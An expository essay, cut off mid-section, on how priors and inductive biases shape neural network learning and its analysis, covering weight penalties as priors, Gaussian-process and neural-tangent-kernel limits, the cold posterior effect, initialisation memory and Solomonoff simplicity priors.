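# Priors in theory and practice: how prior assumptions shape inference about neural networks

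## What a prior is and where one enters the study of neural networks

A prior assigns each hypothesis a degree of plausibility before the evidence is considered. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising these plausibilities in light of evidence. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly changes them to reduce the error on a set of examples. Priors matter here because many settings of the weights usually fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs, so something besides the examples has to determine which one training produces. Researchers face the same problem when they try to work out what a trained network is doing, because several explanations usually fit their measurements.

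Bayes' rule states how a weighting should change. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior and $P(D \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the weight given to the hypothesis after seeing the data. $P(D)$ is the same for every hypothesis, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

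Suppose a researcher suspects that one layer of a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Her test comes out positive 80% of the time when such a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so a positive result is four times more likely if she is right. If her prior was 0.5, a positive result raises her posterior to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. A colleague who started at 0.05 ends at 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or about 0.17. They agree on how strong the evidence is, since each multiplies the odds by four, but only the first researcher ends up believing the claim. To get from 0.05 to 0.8, the colleague would need evidence 76 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Three independent positive results from tests of this quality would be slightly too weak, with a combined factor of 64.

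Trying to avoid the disagreement with a prior that favours nothing can go badly, as Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) show with a real dataset in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*. A survey of about 3,000 people had suggested that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a uniform prior, which treats every size of difference as equally plausible, the data give a 99.2% probability that attractive parents have more girls. But the human sex ratio is very stable, and known differences between groups are at most about 0.5 points. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points lowers the best estimate to 0.2 points, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 points lowers it to 0.007 points. The uniform prior was a strong claim that large differences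 are plausible, and the data were too weak to correct it. Gelman and colleagues add that the same prior and sample size would have worked fine if the true difference had been 5 points or more.

### Who or what holds the prior

In the study of neural networks, the network, the method of analysis and the researcher can each have a prior. The network and its training procedure together arrive at some functions more readily than others. A method of analysis can return only certain kinds of description, whatever it is applied to. The researcher, like the two colleagues above, finds some claims more likely than others before looking at the evidence.

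Mixing these up can produce false findings. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a model that rewrites a network's activations (the numbers a layer computes for a given input) as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its training discourages it from using many entries at once, so someone who concludes from its output that the network works with a few components at a time may be reporting an assumption of the method.

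Researchers can also mistake their own prior for the network's. To a programmer, the parity function, which outputs 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, is about as simple as functions get. Yet *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* points out that it is hard for neural networks to learn, so program length in an ordinary programming language can't be the measure of what is simple for a network. And even if training does favour simple functions, it doesn't follow that a simple account of the network's inner workings is likely to be true, because a complicated arrangement of weights can compute a simple function.

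### Priors, inductive biases and heuristics

In the strict sense, a prior is a probability distribution that Bayes' rule can multiply by a likelihood. Much of what machine-learning researchers call a prior is looser than this, and the broader term is inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, and credits him with a proof that a learner without any such basis can do no better than memorise. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the smoother of two functions is an inductive bias but not a prior in the strict sense, because it doesn't specify how much more probable the smoother function is. A heuristic is looser still. It is a rule of thumb, such as stopping training early, that people keep because it tends to help.

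Inductive biases can be hard or soft, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call restriction and preference. A straight-line model cannot represent a curve, whereas a large network can represent nearly any function but ends up at some more often than others. The Bayesian version of this distinction, which they take from work by Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov, separates a prior's support (the functions it gives nonzero probability) from how it spreads probability over them. A function outside the support keeps zero probability whatever the data, since zero times any likelihood is zero, but one with a low prior can become probable given enough data.

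No choice of prior is free of assumptions. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that every learning method a computer can run makes restrictive assumptions, which work well for some kinds of data and badly for others, and that the merit of a Bayesian analysis is that it locates these assumptions in the prior.

Priors are harder to find when nobody chose them on purpose. An explicit prior is written down, as a distribution or as a term in the training objective. An implicit prior is a by-product of the architecture or the optimiser. For example, suppose a model outputs $w_1 + w_2$ and its only training example has a target output of 2. The weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent started from (0, 0) stops at (1, 1), because the error depends on both weights in the same way and so each step moves them by the same amount. Of all the perfect fits,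 (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, though no term in the objective penalises large weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers that stochastic gradient descent (the standard small-step training method) does the same for linear regression in general whenever there are at least as many features as examples.

No such result covers deep networks in general. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) takes an empirical approach, which is to guess the form of an explicit penalty that might have the same effect as training and then estimate the penalty's parameters. Researchers can then compare rival guesses. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that researchers still lack the vocabulary to say how the inductive biases of two networks with different common activation functions differ without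 training both and comparing them.

### Why a penalty is a prior

Explicit priors are more common in engineering than the word is. Engineers routinely train a network by minimising a loss, which measures misfit to the data, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. To see the prior in this, write Bayes' rule for the weights $w$, take logarithms and change the sign:

$$-\log P(w \mid D) = -\log P(D \mid w) - \log P(w) + \text{constant}.$$

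If the loss is the first term on the right and the penalty is the second, minimising their sum maximises the posterior. The resulting weights are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability (or the highest posterior density, if the weights are continuous).

What the penalty looks like depends on the prior. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) works through the Gaussian case for network weights. Assume that each target $y_i$ is the network's output $f_w(x_i)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_y^2$, and give every weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a negative square plus a constant, so after multiplying through by $2\sigma_y^2$ the quantity to minimise is

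$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f_w(x_i)\big)^2 + \nu \sum_j w_j^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_w^2}.$$

This is ordinary squared error with a squared penalty, known as ridge regression when the model is linear. Engineers usually set the penalty strength $\nu$ by trial and error. It equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so halving the prior's standard deviation quadruples $\nu$.

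A Laplace prior can replace the Gaussian. Its density, $\frac{1}{2s}e^{-|w|/s}$, has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. The negative logarithm of this density is $|w|/s$ plus a constant, so the penalty becomes $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, as in the method called the lasso. *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) gives the conversion as $\lambda = 2\sigma_y^2/s$, so the penalty weakens as the prior widens.

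The two penalties have different effects on a single weight estimated from one observation $y$ of its value. With $\nu = 1$, the squared penalty halves $y$, so 3 becomes 1.5 and 0.8 becomes 0.4. With $\lambda = 2$, the absolute-value penalty moves $y$ toward zero by 1 and stops at zero, so 3 becomes 2 and 0.8 becomes exactly 0. This is why people use the absolute-value penalty when they want most coefficients to be zero.

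The ridge penalty seems to express ignorance about a coefficient's sign but not about its size, although *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes its centring of every coefficient at zero as a statement of ignorance. The narrowest of the sex-ratio priors was also centred on zero, and it nearly determined the answer. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that unpenalised maximum likelihood is MAP estimation with a uniform prior, so dropping the penalty still leaves a prior assumption in place.

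The equivalence holds only for the peak of the posterior, which matters later when sparsity comes up. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* quotes the statistician Trevor Hastie's remark that the lasso estimate is the peak under a Laplace prior, while the mean of the same posterior isn't sparse. The exact zeros come from reporting the peak; the Laplace prior itself, like any continuous prior, gives zero probability to a weight being exactly zero. A penalty also doesn't identify a single prior. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) starts from a spike-and-slab prior, which puts some probability at exactly zero and spreads the rest, and computes the penalty whose minimiser is the posterior *mean* under that prior. A penalised estimate can therefore be the peak of one posterior and the mean of another, so the penalty an engineer used doesn't reveal what she believed about the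 weights. Often she had no particular beliefs about them and wanted steadier estimates.

### From weights to functions

Beliefs about individual weights are hard to have in any case. What matters is what the network does, and the same prior looks quite different from there. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, define the function prior $P(f)$ as the probability that a network computes the function $f$ when its parameters are random draws:

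$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\left[f_\theta = f\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $p(\theta)$ for the weight prior and $f_\theta$ for the function that the parameters produce.

The smallest case is a single unit that takes an input $x$, either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $wx + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its weight $w$ and bias $b$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The output depends only on the sign of $b$ at $x = 0$ and only on the sign of $w + b$ at $x = 1$, so four functions are possible.

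| Output at $x=0$ | Output at $x=1$ | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $b > 0$ and $w + b > 0$ | 3/8 |
| 0 | 0 | $b \le 0$ and $w + b \le 0$ | 3/8 |
| 0 | 1 | $b \le 0$ and $w + b > 0$ | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | $b > 0$ and $w + b \le 0$ | 1/8 |

Each draw is a point $(w, b)$ in the plane. Two independent standard normals favour no direction, so the probability of a wedge with its tip at the origin is its angle divided by 360 degrees. The lines $b = 0$ and $w + b = 0$ cross at 45 degrees, which leaves two wedges of 135 degrees for the constant functions and two of 45 degrees for the others. Each constant function is therefore three times as probable as each non-constant one, even though the draw treats positive and negative weights alike. This happens because both outputs share the term $b$, which makes them more likely to agree.

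Changing the width of the weight prior changes this. If $b$ has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the two constant functions get about 0.45 each. Mingard and colleagues see the same drift in a unit with seven inputs, where the probability of the all-zero function approaches one half as the spread of $b$ grows. There is an odd consequence for everyday practice. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) observes that engineers commonly leave terms like $b$ out of the penalty, whereas Bayesian networks put a prior on every parameter. Read as a prior, no penalty means a flat distribution over $b$, the limit of ever larger spread, and in that limit the constant functions take all the probability. Neutrality about $b$ is about as far from neutrality about functions as one can get. (Engineers don't draw $b$ from a flat distribution when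 they start training, so this is a point about the Bayesian reading and not a forecast of what their networks learn.)

According to Mingard and colleagues, $P(f)$ should be informative about trained networks as long as stochastic gradient descent behaves roughly like Bayesian inference with $P(f)$ as the prior.

### Bricman's catalogue

In the LessWrong post *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice*, Paul Bricman (2022) tried to compare theorists' priors with engineers'. The post lists four priors, pairs them with machine-learning techniques where possible, and gives a concern about each. A commenter, Garrett Baker, proposed a fifth.

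| Prior | What it favours | Related practice | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Solutions with a short description | Squared and absolute-value penalties on weights | The simplest account of people's behaviour may miss what they value |
| Speed | Solutions that need few computing steps | Adaptive computation time: the network learns how many steps to take, under a penalty for taking many | Quick but undesirable solutions gain too, and accuracy suffers |
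| Structural stability | Solutions that survive small disturbances | Dropout, which disables random units during training; training on adversarial inputs | A system that resists disturbance is hard to correct after deployment |
| Neural tangent kernel | Whatever ways of relating data points the network is predisposed to | A proposal to adjust training in light of the kernel | Somebody still has to define the intended way of relating them |
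| Circuit complexity (Baker) | Computations that a small circuit can carry out | None given | None given |

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Baker added circuit complexity, which he distinguishes from description length, because objects such as trees and tables seemed to him to have only a few narrow interfaces between their parts. When Bricman asked whether this amounted to a preference for modularity, Baker was inclined to say no.

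Bricman argues more broadly that theorists and engineers use the same priors without noticing. He writes that conceptually minded researchers often do not know that these priors already have working implementations, and that engineers tend to see the implementations as tricks that raise performance. He supports this with examples rather than a survey of what either group knows, so it is best taken as an informed impression. He also concedes that some of his entries are closer to heuristics or biases than to priors.

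The pairings are looser than they look in the table. A squared penalty is exactly a Gaussian prior over weights, but it isn't a prior over description lengths. In the one-unit example, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten raises the penalty a hundredfold without changing the function. Under speed, Bricman also lists the logit lens, which reads off a language model's provisional guess at each layer, and linear probes, which fit a simple model to a layer's activations. Both are methods of analysis, and applying them to a finished network doesn't make it faster. He suggests that they could help people build a speed prior into future models, but that would also require a training penalty on the number of layers the network uses before it settles on an answer.

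## Priors over weights and the wide-network limit

Training starts from random weights, usually drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero, with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ for a unit with $n$ inputs. This scaling keeps the unit's total input about the same size however wide the layer is. Weight decay, a squared penalty on the weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior under which the weights are also independent and centred on zero. The prior's variance need not match the variance used at initialisation. Initialisation only sets the starting point, while weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every step.

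Neither assumption is easy to translate into one about the network's behaviour. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to the large number of weights, which obscures how their distribution relates to the data. The network's behaviour also depends on the rest of its architecture. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) points out that the same distribution of weights gives a different distribution of functions if ReLU units (which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise) replace sigmoid units (whose output follows an S-shaped curve).

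*Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) shows how a reasonable-looking weight prior can have an odd consequence. Suppose the network should represent functions with sudden jumps. A unit that computes an S-curve of $wx + b$ switches at $x = -b/w$, and the switch is sharp if $w$ is large. A heavy-tailed prior on $w$ produces some sharp jumps because it makes a few weights enormous. But if $b$ is independent of $w$, the units with the largest $w$ tend to have $b/w$ closest to zero, so the sharp jumps cluster near the middle of the input range, an assumption that someone choosing the two distributions separately probably didn't intend.

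### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Things get simpler when the network is very wide, as Radford Neal found in 1994. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, review his argument and extend it to deep networks. Take one hidden layer of $n$ units with activation function $\phi$:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\phi(u_j \cdot x + a_j).$$

All the parameters are independent random draws with mean zero. The $v_j$ have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ and $b$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$. For a fixed input, the sum has $n$ independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as $n$ grows. The list of outputs for several inputs is likewise a sum of independent random vectors, so it becomes jointly Gaussian. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process.

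Such a process with mean zero has only one other ingredient, its kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs:

$$K(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u \cdot x + a)\,\phi(u \cdot x' + a)\big].$$

Lee and colleagues repeat the argument layer by layer for deeper networks. Each unit in the next layer sums many independent draws from the previous layer's Gaussian process, so it is also Gaussian, and its kernel can be computed from the previous layer's kernel.

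The kernel determines how much an example at one input changes the prediction at another. For ReLU units without biases, the correlation between two outputs depends only on the angle $\theta$ between the inputs:

$$c(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The prior correlation between the network's outputs at two inputs is 1 if the inputs point in the same direction, $1/\pi$ (about 0.32) if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they are opposite. If the prior variance is scaled to 1 and the only training example has a noiseless target of 1, the Bayesian prediction at an input perpendicular to that example is 0.32, and the variance there falls from 1 to 0.90. Applying the formula once per hidden layer gives perpendicular inputs correlations of 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers.

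As depth increases, the prior distinguishes less well between inputs. Lee and colleagues note that in very deep ReLU networks, the outputs for every pair of inputs become fully correlated. With tanh units, all inputs end up with similar outputs if the bias variance dominates, and even similar inputs end up with dissimilar outputs if the weight variance dominates. The Gaussian processes predicted well only near the boundary between these regimes. Engineers choose these variances mainly to keep training stable, but the choice also determines whether the prior over functions is useful.

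Lee and colleagues compared exact Bayesian predictions from the Gaussian process with those of fully connected networks trained by gradient descent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The Gaussian process was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons. With ReLU units and the largest CIFAR-10 training set, it reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the trained network. Widening the trained networks brought their accuracy closer to that of the Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues found no clear advantage from the networks' ability to learn their own representations, but they tested only fully connected networks, which classify images poorly. A convolutional network in a study discussed below reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10, though it also had other advantages, such as training on altered copies of the images.

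Two outputs of a finite network share hidden units, but in the wide-network limit they are independent, so learning one doesn't help with learning the other. The Gaussian limit also depends on the central limit theorem, which requires weights of finite variance. If the weights have sufficiently heavy tails, the limit is instead an α-stable process, whose draws can look as though they jump. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) describes another way to get a non-Gaussian limit, in which the variance of the last hidden layer is itself random and the posterior becomes a Student-t process.

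### What training does in the limit

The Gaussian process describes the network before training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what happens next. Let the loss be half the mean squared error on $N$ examples. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights, and to first order the output at any input $x$ changes by

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

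The neural tangent kernel, $\Theta$, is large when the same weights influence the outputs at $x_i$ and $x$ in the same direction, so that correcting an error at $x_i$ also moves the output at $x$. In an ordinary network, $\Theta$ changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues prove that at infinite width it takes a fixed value at initialisation and keeps it throughout training. As a hidden layer widens, each of its activations changes less during training, but their combined effect on the output does not vanish.

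With $\Theta$ constant, training is a linear process. Collect the errors on the training examples into a vector. Each step multiplies this vector by the same matrix, so it helps to split it along the eigenvectors of $\Theta/N$, each of which is a pattern of errors across the examples. A step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. After $t$ small steps the remaining fraction is

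$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^t \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

If two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 and training runs until $\eta t = 5$, then $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of the initial error remains along the first eigenvector, and $e^{-0.05}$, or about 95%, remains along the second. Reducing the error along the second to 1% of its initial value would take about 92 times as much training.

Which patterns have large eigenvalues? The calculation is easy for inputs spread evenly around a circle, because $\Theta$ then depends only on the angle between two inputs and the eigenvectors are waves. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, the kernel is proportional to $[\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta]/\pi$, which gives:

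| Cycles around the circle | Eigenvalue | Error left at $\eta t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 0.61 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.017 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.0065 | 97% |

The network learns slow waves long before fast ones. (Without biases, this network can't represent waves with 3, 5 or any higher odd number of cycles, so their eigenvalues are zero.) Researchers use the term "spectral bias", which appears in the title of a 2019 paper by Nasim Rahaman and co-workers, for this tendency to learn low frequencies first. Spectral bias gives a reason to stop training early. Jacot and colleagues observe that the directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, and give high-frequency functions under a common smoothing kernel as an example. Stopping early leaves those directions mostly unfitted, which reduces overfitting if the fine detail is noise but misses real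 structure if it is signal.

On real data, the speeds vary widely. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues measured leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, the largest belonging to a nearly constant function. The formula predicts that the error along that function halves by $\eta t \approx 15$, and the error along the next by about 640. They also trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 toward a target that differed from the starting function only along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.00108. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely.

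Even in the wide-network limit, training all the layers by gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference with the function prior at initialisation. Jacot and colleagues show that, averaged over initialisations, the fully trained network is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$, whereas Bayesian updating of the random network's own distribution would use $K$. In this limit, the tangent kernel exactly describes the predisposition that Bricman hoped to read off it, which depends on both the network and its training. Each trained network also keeps a remnant of its random starting function, which vanishes at the training inputs but not between them.

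Real networks depart from this picture because they learn features. When $\Theta$ is constant, the measure of which inputs are alike does not improve with training, and each individual hidden unit responds almost as it did when its weights were random. In Jacot and colleagues' experiment, the kernel visibly grew within 200 steps at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. This behavior also depends on how the weights are scaled. Their scaling greatly reduces the effect of each weight on training in wide layers, and Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that infinitely wide networks with a different scaling do learn features. The order in the table is therefore a fair guide to the start of training and to very wide networks under Jacot and colleagues' scaling. But a network that has learned a feature for some rapidly varying pattern may then learn that pattern quickly.

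### Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect

A Bayesian neural network uses an explicit prior over its weights. It predicts by averaging over many settings of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. The standard prior is a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, and *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* recommends it. Exact averaging is infeasible for large networks, so people either sample weights with a random walk that visits them in proportion to the posterior, or use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

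If the prior and likelihood were right, the average should predict at least as well as any single network. Wenzel and Roth (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the reverse. They sampled carefully from the posteriors of popular deep networks, and the averaged predictions were systematically worse than those of single networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior with a temperature $T$ well below 1:

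$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1/4$, a weight setting with twice the posterior density of another counts 16 times as much instead of twice as much. Bayes' rule doesn't contain a $T$, so the improvement from cooling, known as the cold posterior effect, suggests that something in the model is wrong. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$, cooling counts every training example $1/T$ times and narrows the prior to variance $T\sigma^2$.

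Wenzel and Roth suspected the prior, but in 2021 Laurence Aitchison suggested that the data might be responsible. Benchmark datasets like CIFAR-10 are curated, and if their makers keep an image only when several labellers agree, one recorded label carries the evidence of several, so it would be correct to count it more than once. The same year, Pavel Izmailov and co-workers pointed to data augmentation, which means training on flipped or cropped copies of each image, because the resulting formula is no longer a valid likelihood.

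Data augmentation is the explanation for the cold posterior effect with the strongest experimental support. According to *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), turning augmentation off nearly removes the effect in practice, including in all of Wenzel and Roth's examples. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) offers a mechanism. The usual likelihood ignores the correlation between augmented copies of an image, and in simplified settings, cooling the resulting wrong posterior gives exactly the right one. But in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built models that include augmentation in a valid likelihood, and the effect persisted. These findings are compatible, since removing augmentation is different from modelling it properly,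 but together they mean that an invalid likelihood can't fully explain the effect.

The cold posterior effect may have no single cause. Noci and Roth (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone, and they didn't expect a simple fix. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes from earlier studies that the causes all seem to involve overestimating label noise or underfitting. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect implies both underfitting and a misspecified prior or likelihood. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) described the effect as not completely explained.

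If the prior is at fault, one remedy is to match it to the distribution of trained weights. In 2021, Vincent Fortuin and co-workers found heavy tails in fully connected layers trained by stochastic gradient descent and recommended heavy-tailed priors for them. However, *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* reports that neither heavy-tailed nor correlated priors remove the effect in convolutional networks trained with augmentation. Copying trained weights is also questionable in principle, because they already reflect the data and the optimiser. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* asks whether a prior should reinforce their heavy tails or counteract them. Heavy-tailed priors also make optimisation harder, because their pull on a weight weakens as the weight grows. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting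 priors* avoids this by giving each weight a Gaussian prior of unknown width. The overall prior is heavy-tailed, but for any given widths the penalty is quadratic in the weights.

Newer papers report the effect in other settings and suggest that its causes are even more varied. In *Priors Matter* (2025), performance was better at lower temperatures in Bayesian deep Q-learning, where a network learns the value of actions in simple video games. Curated labels can't be the reason there, because the task uses no human labels. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) varied the width of the prior in a toy generative model and found that cooling helped when the prior was narrow and warming helped when it was wide. At least in that model, the best temperature partly corrects for the prior's width.

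The approximation can also be at fault. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that, for a common kind of variational inference that ignores correlations between weights, a suitable temperature below 1 recovers the exact posterior's predictions in Gaussian cases. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in networks without activation functions. Past a certain width, the best variational approximation switches off every hidden unit, and the predictions return to the Gaussian process prior as if there were no data. Neither result explains Wenzel and Roth's original finding, which came from sampling, but they do mean that an improvement from cooling a variational network doesn't show that the prior was bad.

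### Whether training erases the initialisation

Most engineers never compute a posterior, so for them the initial distribution matters only if its effects survive training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this with ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the standard spread of the initial weights by 25 factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and combined these with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, which makes 6,250 trained networks. Their measure, initialisation memory, is the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across the 25 factors. Further runs varied the learning rate and the penalty on squared weights. The results at batch size 128 were:

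| Training procedure | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Adam, AdamW, Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3, 4.7, 4.0 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| The same with penalty 0.001 | 17.4 |
| The same with penalty 0.005 | 0.9 |
| The same with penalty 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned standard SGD recipe | 0.0 |

Adam, AdamW and Muon are optimisers that rescale the gradient before each step. With plain SGD at the low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initial weights to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy stayed above 99.5%. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 only narrowed the gap at batch size 16 from 22.8 points to 21.9. That check used a single seed, as did several of the penalty runs, and the test of the standard recipe covered only the two extreme factors. Even so, seed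 noise is an unlikely explanation for differences this large.

Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that has two weights and outputs $abx$. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so the solution depends on the initial weights however long training lasts. A squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies this imbalance by $e^{-2\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. For the run with penalty 0.001, $\lambda s$ was about 0.94, which in the two-weight model leaves 15% of the imbalance. For penalty 0.005 it was about 4.7, which leaves less than 0.01%. The measured gaps of 17.4 and 0.9 points fit this well, though Das and colleagues offer the formula as an organising principle, not a theorem about ResNets.

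They conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation accumulated during training, not from the random network. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it varied only the scale of the weights and so can't show how much of the final bias comes from the architecture. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, so multiplying most layers' weights by a constant barely changes the function they compute. However, an SGD step changes the direction of larger weights less, so part of the 26.5-point gap may be a lasting effect of slow learning rather than of a different prior over functions.

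Das and colleagues call for tests in larger settings, such as bigger image datasets and language models. They cite recent evidence that the random seed has a lasting effect on language models, including a 2026 paper by Yao Tong and co-workers on identifying the seed from which a language model was trained.

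## Simplicity priors in theory

Gaussian weight priors and tangent kernels describe what a particular network favours. A more ambitious idea is to use the same prior for all learning problems, giving simpler hypotheses higher probability. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring how simple something is by counting the bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. Researchers still use this definition to try to explain why large networks generalise.

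### Program length and the Solomonoff prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that outputs it on a universal machine $U$, meaning one that can run any program:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a short program (print "01" 500,000 times), but a million coin flips almost certainly don't, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of strings have a program that is $k$ or more bits shorter than the string itself. For $k = 20$, this is about one in 500,000. No algorithm can compute $K$, the length of the shortest program, for every string. Any program that outputs the string gives an upper limit on $K$, but some shorter programs may still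 be running, and no procedure can always tell which of them will eventually output the string.

Solomonoff turned program lengths into probabilities. Suppose the machine reads random bits as its program. It reads a particular program of length $|p|$ with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so the probability that its output begins with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum leaves out programs that merely extend another program on the list. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. To weight hypotheses instead of data, people use $P(h) = 2^{-K(h)}$, with programs written so that none is the beginning of another. This keeps the total probability at or below one.

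A predictor that averages over many hypotheses in this way has a strong guarantee, which Sterkenburg derives in one line. If the average is $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, then $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ for every hypothesis $i$, and therefore

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The left-hand side is the averaged predictor's total log loss, which grows whenever the predictor gives a low probability to what happens next. A hypothesis with prior weight $2^{-100}$ can beat the averaged predictor by at most 100 bits in total, however long the sequence.

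### What the additive constant lets in

Program length depends on the machine. The invariance theorem limits how much:

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV}.$$

The constant $c_{UV}$ is the length of a program that makes $U$ simulate $V$, and it doesn't depend on $x$. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol therefore goes to zero as the string gets longer. But as Sterkenburg points out, the difference can be arbitrarily large if the machine is chosen after the string is fixed.

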